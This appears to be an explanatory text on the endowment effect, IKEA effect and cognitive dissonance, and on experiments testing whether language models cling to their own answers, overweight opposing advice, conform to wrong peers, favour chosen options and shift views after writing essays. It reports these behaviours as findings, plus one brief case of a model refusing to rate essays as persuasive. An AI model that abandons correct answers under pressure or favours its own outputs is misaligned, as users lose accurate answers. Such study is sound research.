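Owners may ask for more because they don't want to sell below the usual price. Weaver and Frederick (2012), in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, propose that people compare any offer with a reference price, usually the price in the shops. Suppose again that a mug is worth $4 to both owner and buyer, but that shops sell it for $6. The owner sees $4 as a bad deal and asks for more, while the buyer offers only $4. If the shop price were also $4, the two would agree. If it were $2, the owner would accept $4, but the buyer would refuse to pay that much.

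Most people value a typical mug or pen at less than its shop price, so experiments with such goods usually produce high selling prices. Weaver and Frederick varied both shop price and ownership to separate their effects. They told some participants that a nearby cinema sold a box of sweets for $4.00 and others that a discount store sold it for $1.49. With the cinema price, owners asked for an average of $2.88 and buyers offered $1.54. With the discount price, owners asked for $1.58 and buyers offered $1.20, a difference that was not significant.

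People may think of sweets differently at the cinema, so the next experiment changed only the price sticker on a mechanical pencil. With a $2.29 sticker, owners asked for $1.51 and buyers offered 68 cents. With a 79-cent sticker, owners asked for 82 cents and buyers offered 92 cents. The owners had the pencil in both cases, so a theory based only on loss or only on ownership cannot explain why the gap disappeared.

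The theory also predicts that the gap should return when the reference price is very low, because buyers will then offer less. Weaver and Frederick found this with a ticket that had a one-in-three chance of winning $2.50. Selling prices were about twice buying prices when the instructions emphasised either the $2.50 prize or the two-in-three chance of winning nothing. The difference was negligible when the instructions gave the average winnings of 83 cents.

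Owning something might also change what people believe about its price. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, gave some students a university water bottle that sold for £6.99. Owners asked for a median of £4.00 and buyers offered £1.00. Everyone then estimated the range of water bottle prices across the market, from the price that 10 per cent of bottles fall below to the price that 90 per cent fall below, with rewards for the most accurate estimates. Owners and buyers gave similar estimates, which suggests that they had the same beliefs about the market but applied them differently.

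In a second experiment, participants also judged the item's quality, which let Achtypi and colleagues work out what each person thought an item of that quality should cost. Owners asked for roughly that amount, while buyers offered much less. The researchers consider both prices fairly sensible, because someone who doesn't particularly want a water bottle should buy one only if it is a bargain. On this view, the gap doesn't show that owners overrate what they own.

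### Owning without selling

In most of these experiments, the owners were also the sellers. Shu separated the two roles in *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* by giving some students a mug and asking what they would pay for a second, identical one. They offered an average of $4.52. Sellers asked $4.26 for their mug, and people without a mug valued one at $2.47. Students who priced two mugs together valued them at $2.22 each, so the owners were not paying extra to complete a pair.

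None of the other accounts easily explains this result. An owner who buys a second mug gives up no mug, has a buyer's reason to name a low price, and presumably knows as much about shop prices as others do. A second mug should if anything be worth less than the first. The owners also rated the mug as more likeable than non-owners did, an effect Brehm had looked for and not found. Shu attributes it to self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself, which extends to one's possessions. In 1992 James Beggan had found that people rated an ordinary object more favourably if they owned it, and he called this the mere ownership effect.

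The experiment was small, with 90 students in four groups, and the free mug may have made its owners more willing to spend. In a second experiment, Shu had owners and non-owners set prices on behalf of future participants, so their own money was not involved. She concluded that, at the least, ownership influenced prices more than whether the price was for buying or selling. In 2009, Morewedge, Shu and colleagues argued from experiments of this kind that ownership, not loss aversion, causes the endowment effect.

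That conclusion is too strong. The owners in Weaver and Frederick's pencil experiment should also have come to like their pencils more, yet when the sticker showed the lower price, they asked for no more than buyers offered. Achtypi and colleagues likewise found that ownership did not change people's judgements of quality, though people can grow fond of a thing without thinking it better made. Several causes probably contribute, and their relative importance depends on the goods and the procedure. The original explanation, that loss aversion alone causes the gap, is probably the least plausible.

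### Labour and the IKEA effect

Makers value their work highly even when they do not own it. In the main experiments of Norton and colleagues, some people bid their own money for an object they had assembled, and others bid for one they had not. These were buying prices, so the builders were not giving anything up. People who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of $0.78 for it, while people who had received a ready-made box bid $0.48.

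In another experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes. They bid an average of $0.23 for their own, while people who had folded nothing bid $0.05 for the same amateur work and $0.27 for origami by experts. The makers therefore valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued expert work. The makers also wrongly expected other people to share their opinion, which goes beyond affection for something they had made.

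The effect depended on finishing the work. People who completed an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, and people whom the researchers stopped two steps before the end bid $0.59. The extra value also disappeared when people built a Lego model and then took it apart. Labour alone therefore does not produce the effect, although an unfinished box is also less useful than a finished one.

Norton and colleagues' explanation, successful labour, resembles effort justification, the idea from dissonance theory that people value a thing more to avoid admitting they wasted their work. If effort justification causes the effect, harder work should make it larger. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested this with children in *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018). The effect appeared at about age five, but among five- and six-year-olds it did not depend on how hard they worked. Ownership alone could not explain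 it either. The researchers suggest that children begin to value what they make once they connect it with their idea of themselves.

Evidence from adults who create things with AI points in a similar direction. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States. Creators felt less connected to work they had made with AI than to work they had made without it, and considered it a less authentic expression of themselves. Their sense that the work contained less of their love statistically accounted for part of the difference in authenticity, even after the researchers allowed for perceived effort and quality. The researchers also report ruling out effort justification.

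This is indirect evidence about the IKEA effect, because feeling that a work is authentic is different from putting a high price on it. The statistical link between love and authenticity also does not show that one causes the other, since creators may be describing the same feeling when they say that a work contains their love and when they call it authentic. Together with the experiments on children, though, this evidence suggests that effort matters less for its own sake than as one way people come to see a thing as part of themselves.

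### What each explanation requires

Loss aversion can explain the gap only if the owner expects to feel worse without the thing and treats having it as normal. It should not affect someone who sets a price for a stranger's mug. The mere ownership explanation requires an owner who connects the thing with themselves and wants to think well of themselves. This effect should raise the owner's ratings and buying prices as well as selling prices, and may extend to other things of the same kind.

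A person can dislike bad deals without being attached to the goods. They only need a belief about the going price and a reluctance to accept less, and an agent selling for someone else could have both. A language model could pick up such beliefs from the prices in its training text. Bargaining strategy requires even less, only a habit of starting high when selling and low when buying.

Effort justification requires someone who has worked, remembers the work and would be unhappy to have wasted it. If overvaluing comes from the link to the self instead, a person might overvalue something that took no effort, as long as they saw it as their own creation.

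## Do language models hold on to answers because they chose them?

People tend to overvalue things they connect with themselves. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be an earlier answer that the transcript presents as its own. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model keeps such an answer because the model itself gave it. The figures below come from their July 2025 preprint, which was followed by a journal version in 2026. Nearly all of the figures concern Gemma 3 12B, which is now an old model.

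### The two-turn experiment

In the latitude quiz, the model answers each question twice. The second time, its first answer is either visible or replaced with "xx". The second prompt also describes an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, which agrees with the first answer, gives the opposite one, or gives none (again shown as "xx"). The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions, which combined two displays of the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy.

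Across all versions, the model switched to the other option 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. The cleanest comparison is without advice, where the model never switched in 12,000 trials with its answer visible, while the averages imply that it switched about 12 per cent of the time with the answer hidden.

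Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that option by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer gave the model no new information, since the model had produced it from the same question and training.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, who starts from the model's first confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident in b, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy answers a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30 per cent chance of saying a, and if a is right, a 70 per cent chance. The ideal confidence in b is then

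$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

The ideal observer loses 17 points of confidence and stays with b. The table shows the average difference between the model's confidence and the ideal observer's. A positive number means the model is overconfident in the first answer.

| Advice | First answer | Switched | Difference from ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
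| None | Visible | 0% | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | near 0% | +0.05 |
| Agreeing | Visible | 0% | +0.09 |
| Opposing | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Opposing | Visible | 39.2% | +0.09 |

Without advice and without its answer in view, the model's confidence was almost exactly right. The two-turn procedure therefore did not distort it.

### Too much weight on disagreement

The table also shows the opposite error. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In the example, the model would lose 43 points instead of 17 and switch to a. Agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

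An ideal observer would follow an opposing adviser only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded the observer's own confidence. When the adviser was right 60 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 92 per cent. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50 per cent, which the prompt describes as random chance, the model switched more often than not until its confidence reached 77 per cent.

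After the researchers subtracted the confidence boost that the model got from seeing its own answer, the model still gave opposing advice twice the proper weight. These two errors partly cancel when the model can see its answer and the adviser disagrees, so its confidence in that case was only 0.09 too high. When the answer is hidden, there is no boost to offset the extra weight given to opposing advice.

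Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential. But sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others, would normally lead a model to overweight advice that agrees with it too, and Gemma 3 12B hardly did. The position of the advice may also have contributed. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a bare note naming a wrong option, on questions it otherwise almost never missed. The model's error rate was 10.9 per cent when the note was in the system prompt and 21.7 per cent when it came after the options, just before the answer, which is where Kumaran and colleagues put their advice.

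Newer models also give up correct answers, though at very different rates. In *Who Flips?* (June 2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues had seven models answer exam questions, then showed them an argument for a wrong option with no sign that a user disagreed. Qwen3.5-35B dropped 17.5 per cent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 dropped 23.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B dropped 97.3 per cent. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (August 2026), a unanimous wrong group made 23 open-weight models abandon correct answers on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 71.0 per cent of free-recall questions. Neither study compares the models with an ideal observer, and a good argument for a wrong option is some reason to doubt one's answer, so these results don't establish that models give way 2.6 times too much.

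### Copying, context or ownership

A model might keep a visible answer for reasons unrelated to having chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues tested three possibilities. The simplest is that the model copies its earlier answer without reading the question again. To test this, they asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task easy enough for the model to get right every time, and in one condition they replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong number. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own answer, so it must have processed the question again.

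The control rules out pure copying, but the model still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, so it may still copy to some extent. Copying could play a larger part in a question about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, where the model has much less knowledge to draw on.

The second possibility is that text in the context outweighs what a model learned in training. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the context contained the evidence as well as the model's answer. The model switched answers 17.2 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2 per cent when it was hidden, nearly the same difference as for real cities.

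In the third control, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model then switched 33.2 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, a difference within chance. They conclude that the model was attached to the answer as its own and compare this with the human findings. This control matters most for self-favouring because the same letter stays in view and only its stated source changes.

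### Newer models

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, October 2026) contains the closest repeat of the comparison between visible and hidden answers. A model first completed a statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model completed the statement again. Its first answer either stayed in the transcript or was replaced by "(answer submitted)". Ni and Zou used only facts that the model knew. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the peers' answer.

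| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

Three of the four models held on to their answer more firmly when they could see it, and for Qwen3.5-4B the effect was much larger than Kumaran and colleagues had found for Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of the four, held on less firmly when it could see its answer. It was also the only model that received the peers' statements in a user turn, as if a user had made them, so the format may explain part of the difference. Ni and Zou treat this comparison as exploratory.

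Models of about the same age also differ in how readily they update an answer. *DERELAB* (August 2026) includes conversations in which new information changes the right answer. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43 per cent of these and Qwen3-32B in 48 per cent, while Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5-mini did so in at most 5 per cent. Models may have kept some of these answers only because they failed to work out what the new information implied.

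Results from the third control are more mixed. Ni chose questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time, and used cases where its first answer was right. A bare note from "another participant" naming a wrong option then led to a wrong final answer 27.6 per cent of the time. The note's effect shrank by 22.3 percentage points when the transcript included the model's own worked answer as its previous turn, and by 22.2 points when Ni presented the identical text as another participant's solution. Presenting the answer as the model's own therefore seemed not to reduce the note's effect any further, although the data could not exclude a difference of five points.

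The two results are compatible because the models saw different kinds of answer. The model in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment saw a single letter, whereas Ni's saw several sentences of reasoning, which can support an answer whoever wrote them. When Ni showed only the conclusion as the model's own turn, it protected the answer against the bare note about as well as the full text did. A bare conclusion from someone else is closest to the third control, but so many outputs in that case ran past the length limit that Ni inferred nothing from it.

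The model also held on to its wrong answers. A note giving the correct answer without an explanation fixed 80.2 per cent of them when no earlier answer was in view, but only 23.3 per cent when the model could see its own wrong reasoning. Adding an explanation raised the second figure to 71.4 per cent.

In *Beyond Sycophancy* (July 2026), Wang and Koch tested the effect of the stated source more directly. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale, then presented a position the model had not favoured as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. Because the researchers picked the position, an existing preference cannot explain why a model would adopt it, as in Henkel and Mather's experiment with false reminders. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position 91 per cent of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44 per cent when it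 was attributed to the user and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI.

Newer models showed a difference in the same direction between "own" and "another AI", but it was far smaller, ranging from 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch also tested different wordings on four models and found that the word "your" accounted for most of the effect. The wording made almost no difference in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

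Models were more likely to adopt a planted position when told it was their own, but no less likely to give it up. After a model had adopted the position, the researchers presented an argument for its original view. GPT-4o still preferred the planted position about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of who had supposedly held it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 47 per cent of the time overall.

Labelling an argument as a model's own can also make the model more likely to abandon its first answer. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told models that the argument for the wrong option was their own work from an earlier session, rather than giving no source, the models dropped a further 7.1 per cent of their correct answers on average. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and under one point for Gemma-4-26B and Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the increase might come from naming any source at all.

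In the 2026 evidence, most of the tested models still hold on to an answer when it is visible, as Kumaran and colleagues claimed. There is less support for their claim that models do this because the answer is their own. That effect depends on the model and on how much reasoning comes with the answer, and it is small in some of the newest models.

### Choosing between options

The human experiments used choices between roommates and job candidates, which, unlike quiz questions, have no right answers. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted those choices for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. The paper appeared in April 2025, so all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

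They gave 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families a memory task using the options from Henkel and Mather. Each model chose one option from each of five pairs. Every option had ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound". Later in the same conversation, the model had to say which option each feature belonged to, with some new features mixed in. The descriptions were still in its context, so a careful reader would have made no mistakes.

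Most models matched good features to the right option more accurately when it was the one they had chosen. The results for faults varied. Llama 3.1 8B showed a stronger bias than people do, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias in the task as a whole. The GPT models tended to assign faults to the chosen option as well, which does not suggest favouritism. In the sum that Mather and colleagues used, wrongly assigning a good feature to the chosen option and wrongly assigning it a fault have opposite signs, so if a model named the chosen option whenever it was in doubt, its errors would roughly cancel out.

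Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones of the same family and generation. Most models also recognised the new features as new and showed no bias about them, whereas people's bias often extends to features they never saw.

Zhuang and colleagues expected better models to make fewer reading errors, which would hide any bias, so they designed a second task that does not depend on memory. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features, randomly assigned. A second agent received both descriptions and the decision, and explained what the neutral features suggested about each candidate. GPT-4o then scored the explanations from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). The researchers ran this task 50 times for each of 19 models.

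All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral features unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. Llama 3.1 70B showed the least bias. The same pattern appeared in four other settings, including healthcare and public policy. Zhuang and colleagues also gave the task to 284 people, most with university degrees, who averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a wider gap than many of the models showed.

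The memory task is closer to the human memory finding, since it uses the same options and tests for the same error, but the errors probably arise differently. People forget and then guess in a way that favours their choice, while a model misreads text that it still has in full. This form of the bias should mostly disappear as models get better at reading long contexts, and may already have done so in Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

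The evaluation task has the weakness that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiment. Assigning features at random makes the candidates equal on average, but one may still look better in any single run, and the first agent presumably chooses that one. A neutral feature looks better beside a good record than beside a poor one, so the scores could differ even if nobody had chosen. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to tell the second agent about a decision made by coin toss.

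One variation comes closer to testing the choice itself. When Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you", the average score of the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and that of the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3, widening the gap between them from 3.9 to 5.8 points. However, they tested the gap within each wording and not the increase between wordings, and their standard errors are large enough that the increase could be due to chance. Wang and Koch's finding about "your" makes a real effect more plausible, at least for models of that age.

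### Holding on and valuing

A model can stick to a choice without valuing it. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model had to choose secretly among ten numbered options. The researchers picked one by random sampling and placed it in the transcript. The model's later preference matched that pick in about 99 per cent of cases, although no option was better than another. The game required the model to be consistent. A model that is shown its earlier quiz answer and asked for its "final answer" may also be treating consistency as part of the task.

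A model can also repeat an answer without being attached to it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (October 2026) compares models' immediate answers with those they give after step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer. A model that makes a mistake twice may lack the same knowledge both times, so only a comparison with cases where the first answer is hidden can show whether seeing it mattered.

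The same raw scores determine both the model's confidence in an answer and which answer it gives. When the score for b rises, the model becomes both "more confident" in b and less likely to switch away from it. The rise of 0.21 in confidence and the lower rate of switching are therefore closer to two measurements of one quantity than to independent evidence. Although the rise concerns the model's opinion of the answer, it adds little to the evidence that the model values that answer. For Brehm's participants, by contrast, choosing a toaster and rating it on an eight-point scale were separate acts.

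Stated confidence is a separate measure, and it does not show a general rise. In February 2026, Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models to elaborate on their own answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 3.2 percentage points less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. This is weak evidence because each model was tested on only 15 questions. One follow-up prompt also asked what the model was least confident about, which may have encouraged doubt.

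An earlier answer also affects how a model answers related questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own turn and then asked a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by whether chess is physically demanding. In 22 open-weight models, the planted word changed the odds of a "Yes" to the second question, upwards for some pairs of questions and downwards for others. Copying cannot explain the downward shifts. But the shifts don't show that the models came to rate the planted answer more highly. Armstrong also always put the word in the model's own turn, so the effect might be the same if someone else had said it.

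An experiment to show that models value what they chose would have to look more like the later human experiments. The researcher would assign the choice at random, tell the model that the choice was its own or another's, and then have the model rate both options on a scale that wasn't used to make the choice. Wang and Koch's planted positions meet the first two conditions, but their models answered on the same scale as the planted position. Experiments in which models re-rate their own work come closer to meeting the third condition.

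## Do language models shift their views to match what they have written?

Essays are a better test than quiz answers of whether a model comes to favour what it has produced, because a researcher can decide which side the model argues and then ask for its opinion on a separate scale. Psychologists have used this method, called the induced-compliance experiment, on people since the 1950s.

### From rewards to free choice

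In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a deliberately tedious task, turning pegs on a board. They then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Afterwards, people rated the task from −5 (extremely dull) to 5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1 and −0.05 among those paid $20, according to figures that Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. A control group that was not asked to lie gave it −0.45.

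According to Festinger's theory, the smaller payment left people fonder of the task because $1 was not a good enough reason to lie. The lie therefore caused conflict, which people could ease by deciding that the task had been fairly interesting after all. People paid $20 had a good enough reason to lie, so they felt little conflict.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, such as students arguing for higher tuition fees. They reminded some participants that they were free to refuse, and simply told the others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that people who believe they volunteered will change their opinion more, because they can't explain the essay by saying they were told to write it. Many psychologists came to regard free choice as essential to the effect.

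### A replication in 39 laboratories

Most of the evidence that people shift their views to match what they have written came from small experiments. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper asked students to argue for a ban on alcohol on campus, and reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations with only ten people in each condition. Two meta-analyses put the average effect in such experiments at 0.81 and 0.51. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) list about a hundred earlier studies, only four of which averaged more than 35 people per condition. With 20 people per condition, a study has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, and studies that do detect it will usually overstate its size.

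Researchers also tended to drop participants who refused to write the essay or who argued for their own side, sometimes about 20 per cent of those in a condition. These participants probably had the strongest opinions, and people with strong opinions are the least likely to change them. Leaving them out can make the rest appear to have changed their opinions, much as Brehm's exclusions could in the free-choice experiment.

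Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed 3,822 of them. Most of those excluded had guessed the purpose of the study or did not expect to be at the same university the next year. The main analysis included students who had not followed the essay instructions.

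Most of the students in the two essay conditions had to argue for higher tuition fees at their own university. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter reminded them that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter just told them to begin. A third group freely agreed to write about other policies the university might look into. Most students had also given their opinion of the fee increase at least a week earlier. The table gives averages on nine-point scales.

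| Essay | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other topics, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Writing in favour of the policy made students somewhat less hostile to it than those in the third group (Cohen's d = 0.26). Having high rather than low choice made no difference (d = −0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), even though students in the high-choice condition felt much freer to refuse.

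Students who argued for the policy also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group. This fits dissonance theory, but the students who felt worse supported the policy less afterwards, so discomfort does not seem to have driven the change. The students may have persuaded themselves by spending five minutes thinking of arguments for one side. Vaidis and colleagues say their experiment cannot rule this out.

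Critics replied that the low-choice condition had not restricted choice enough, because students in it rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. A reanalysis also found that, among students who wrote in favour of the policy, those who felt freer ended up more favourable to it. Sleegers and colleagues answer that nine earlier studies reported support for the theory with even higher ratings of freedom in the low-choice condition. They add that people with strong opinions may feel less free when arguing against those opinions and may also be slower to change them, which would produce the same correlation.

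If free choice had an effect close to the one older studies report, a two-point difference in how free people felt should have produced a detectable difference among thousands of people. Choice may still matter when people feel truly forced to write, but few students in a modern laboratory will feel that way. There is good evidence that writing for one side moves people's opinions slightly towards it, but the evidence that free choice enlarges this effect is now weak.

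### GPT-4o's essays on Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of the researchers, Lehr and Banaji, also worked on the study of models' preference for their own names. They collected the data in late 2024, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The figures below come from the January 2025 preprint, which was later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

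The first study consisted of 150 conversations. In 50, the researchers asked the model for an essay of about 600 words on whether Vladimir Putin is a good or a bad leader. They said it could freely choose which to write, but that they already had some negative essays and needed more positive ones. In another 50 they asked for negative essays in the same way, and in the last 50 they asked for an essay about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

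They then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to give its "true perceptions" and not to base its answers on the previous task, because it might infer from the request for a positive essay that the researchers liked Putin, and rate him highly to please them. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another.

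The instruction to ignore the essay did not remove the effect. The combined rating was about one standard deviation above average after a positive essay, one below after a negative essay, and average after the essay on statistics.

The second study, with 900 conversations, added versions in which the model had no choice. The researchers told it that it "must" write one kind of essay and ended with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

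| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The essay had a large effect even when the model had no choice. Offering a choice widened the gap by 0.56 standard deviations, or about a third. A wish to please the researchers does not easily explain this increase, because "I insist" signals what they want more strongly than "you can freely choose".

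Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as enormous compared with those in people, but Cohen's d exaggerates the difference. It is the gap between two average ratings divided by how much the ratings vary within each group. People disagree a great deal, while repeated runs of one model mostly give similar answers, so the same gap produces a much larger d for the model. In an early pilot study, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 5.14 out of 7 after choosing to write a positive essay and 2.10 after a negative one. That gap of about 3 points gave a d of 7.9, but d would have been about 1.6 if the ratings had varied as much as those of the students in the replication.

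The shift in points is a more meaningful figure. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership about 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his effect on Russia about 2 points higher. These are still large shifts for one essay. The gap in leadership ratings was twice as large in the pilot, whose prompt did not tell the model to disregard the essay. That instruction may have reduced the effect, but the pilot also differed in other ways.

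The effect of choice varied more between studies than the effect of the essay did. In the main study, choice had a much larger effect for positive essays (d = 0.98) than for negative ones (d = 0.25). In the pilot, it had a clear effect for negative essays and none for positive ones. Lehr and colleagues report 12 pilot studies, most of which supported the main results. A few gave less clear support for the effect of choice, particularly those with weaker wording or other flaws. The researchers also repeated the experiment with essays on Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, which confirmed the result, according to the Harvard Gazette.

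GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it had a choice, and those better arguments might then have shifted its views more. To check this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how clear they were, how favourable they were to Putin, and how satisfying they would be to someone who shared their viewpoint. The last rating replaced a planned one for persuasiveness, because Claude would not rate positive essays about Putin as persuasive. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the extra gap due to choice only from 0.56 to 0.53.

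The check makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it is fairly coarse. Claude's average rating for clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every condition, which leaves almost no room for differences to show. The essays could also have differed in ways the four questions didn't cover, such as how many concessions they made to the other side.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of the human sense of self. They do not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort, and they think it most likely mimics a human pattern. They accept that part of the shift may be a "context window effect", in which positive text about Putin makes later text about him more positive. But they argue that this effect should be the same whether or not the model had a choice.

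### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject this argument in a letter to the same journal, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that the sentences about choice are also part of the context, so any effect of choice must itself be a context effect, and a context effect is compatible with an explanation based on selfhood. The question is why these particular words changed the ratings. Small, arbitrary changes to a prompt, even in formatting, can change a model's output dramatically, and nobody attributes those changes to a sense of self. In their view, Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the effect of choice is different.

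They also object that dissonance requires the model to distinguish its own text from text someone else supplied. They repeated the first Putin study three times. In each repeat, GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user's message contained it in others. The first repeat used the chat website and the second used the API. The third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, labelled as the work of either the user or the model. In all three, the ratings moved towards the essay's position, whoever had written it.

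The shift appeared in every version, which is strong evidence that the basic effect does not depend on the model having written the essay. It is weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference, since the shift may have been larger in some versions than in others. Cummins and colleagues also go too far when they deny that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. In Wang and Koch's experiment, GPT-4o adopted a planted position far more often when the prompt presented it as GPT-4o's own. However, that position was an answer without any argument, and 600 words of argument may sway a model regardless of who wrote them.

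The three repeats were of the first study, in which every prompt offered a choice, so they do not test the difference between choice and no choice. That difference is the main evidence for the claim about selfhood. Cummins and colleagues' only argument against that claim is the general one that models are sensitive to prompts. This is reasonable, but arbitrary sensitivity would not usually push ratings up after positive essays and down after negative ones.

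In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had clearly stated that this does not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence. The most informative data would show whether offering a choice still widens the gap when the user supplies the essay. If it does, the effect comes from the wording of the request, not from the model having written the essay.

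The effect of choice also has a simple explanation that does not require a self. People who volunteer to praise a politician usually like him, while people who praise him under orders may not. A model trained to continue human text could have learned this pattern. It would then rate the politician higher after a voluntary essay because a higher rating is the more likely continuation.

The model may also have learned the effect from writing about psychology. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way biases about social groups are. But a model's training text very probably includes decades of textbooks and papers that describe induced-compliance experiments, and the prompts in the choice condition follow the standard wording of those experiments. GPT-4o showed the textbook response to choice, although the students in the largest experiment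 on people did not. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by disguising the experiment.

### Three theories as procedures

Dissonance is only one of the theories psychologists have used to explain these experiments. Matyas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned three theories into explicit procedures for a language model that plays a participant. Before each action, the model answers a fixed series of questions, and its answers are added to the context for the next step.

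In the procedure for Festinger's theory, the model summarises the situation, then lists three attitudes and three beliefs that its character holds. It checks whether any of these contradict each other or the character's behaviour. If it finds an important contradiction, it notes that the character feels discomfort. It then proposes three ways to remove the contradiction, by changing a belief, an attitude or a future action, and stores the most plausible one in the character's memory.

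The procedure for self-consistency theory, which Elliot Aronson proposed in the 1960s, is the same except that a contradiction counts only if it threatens the character's view of themselves as a moral or competent person. Telling a stranger that a dull task was fun might count because it is dishonest, but a mere mismatch between two opinions would not.

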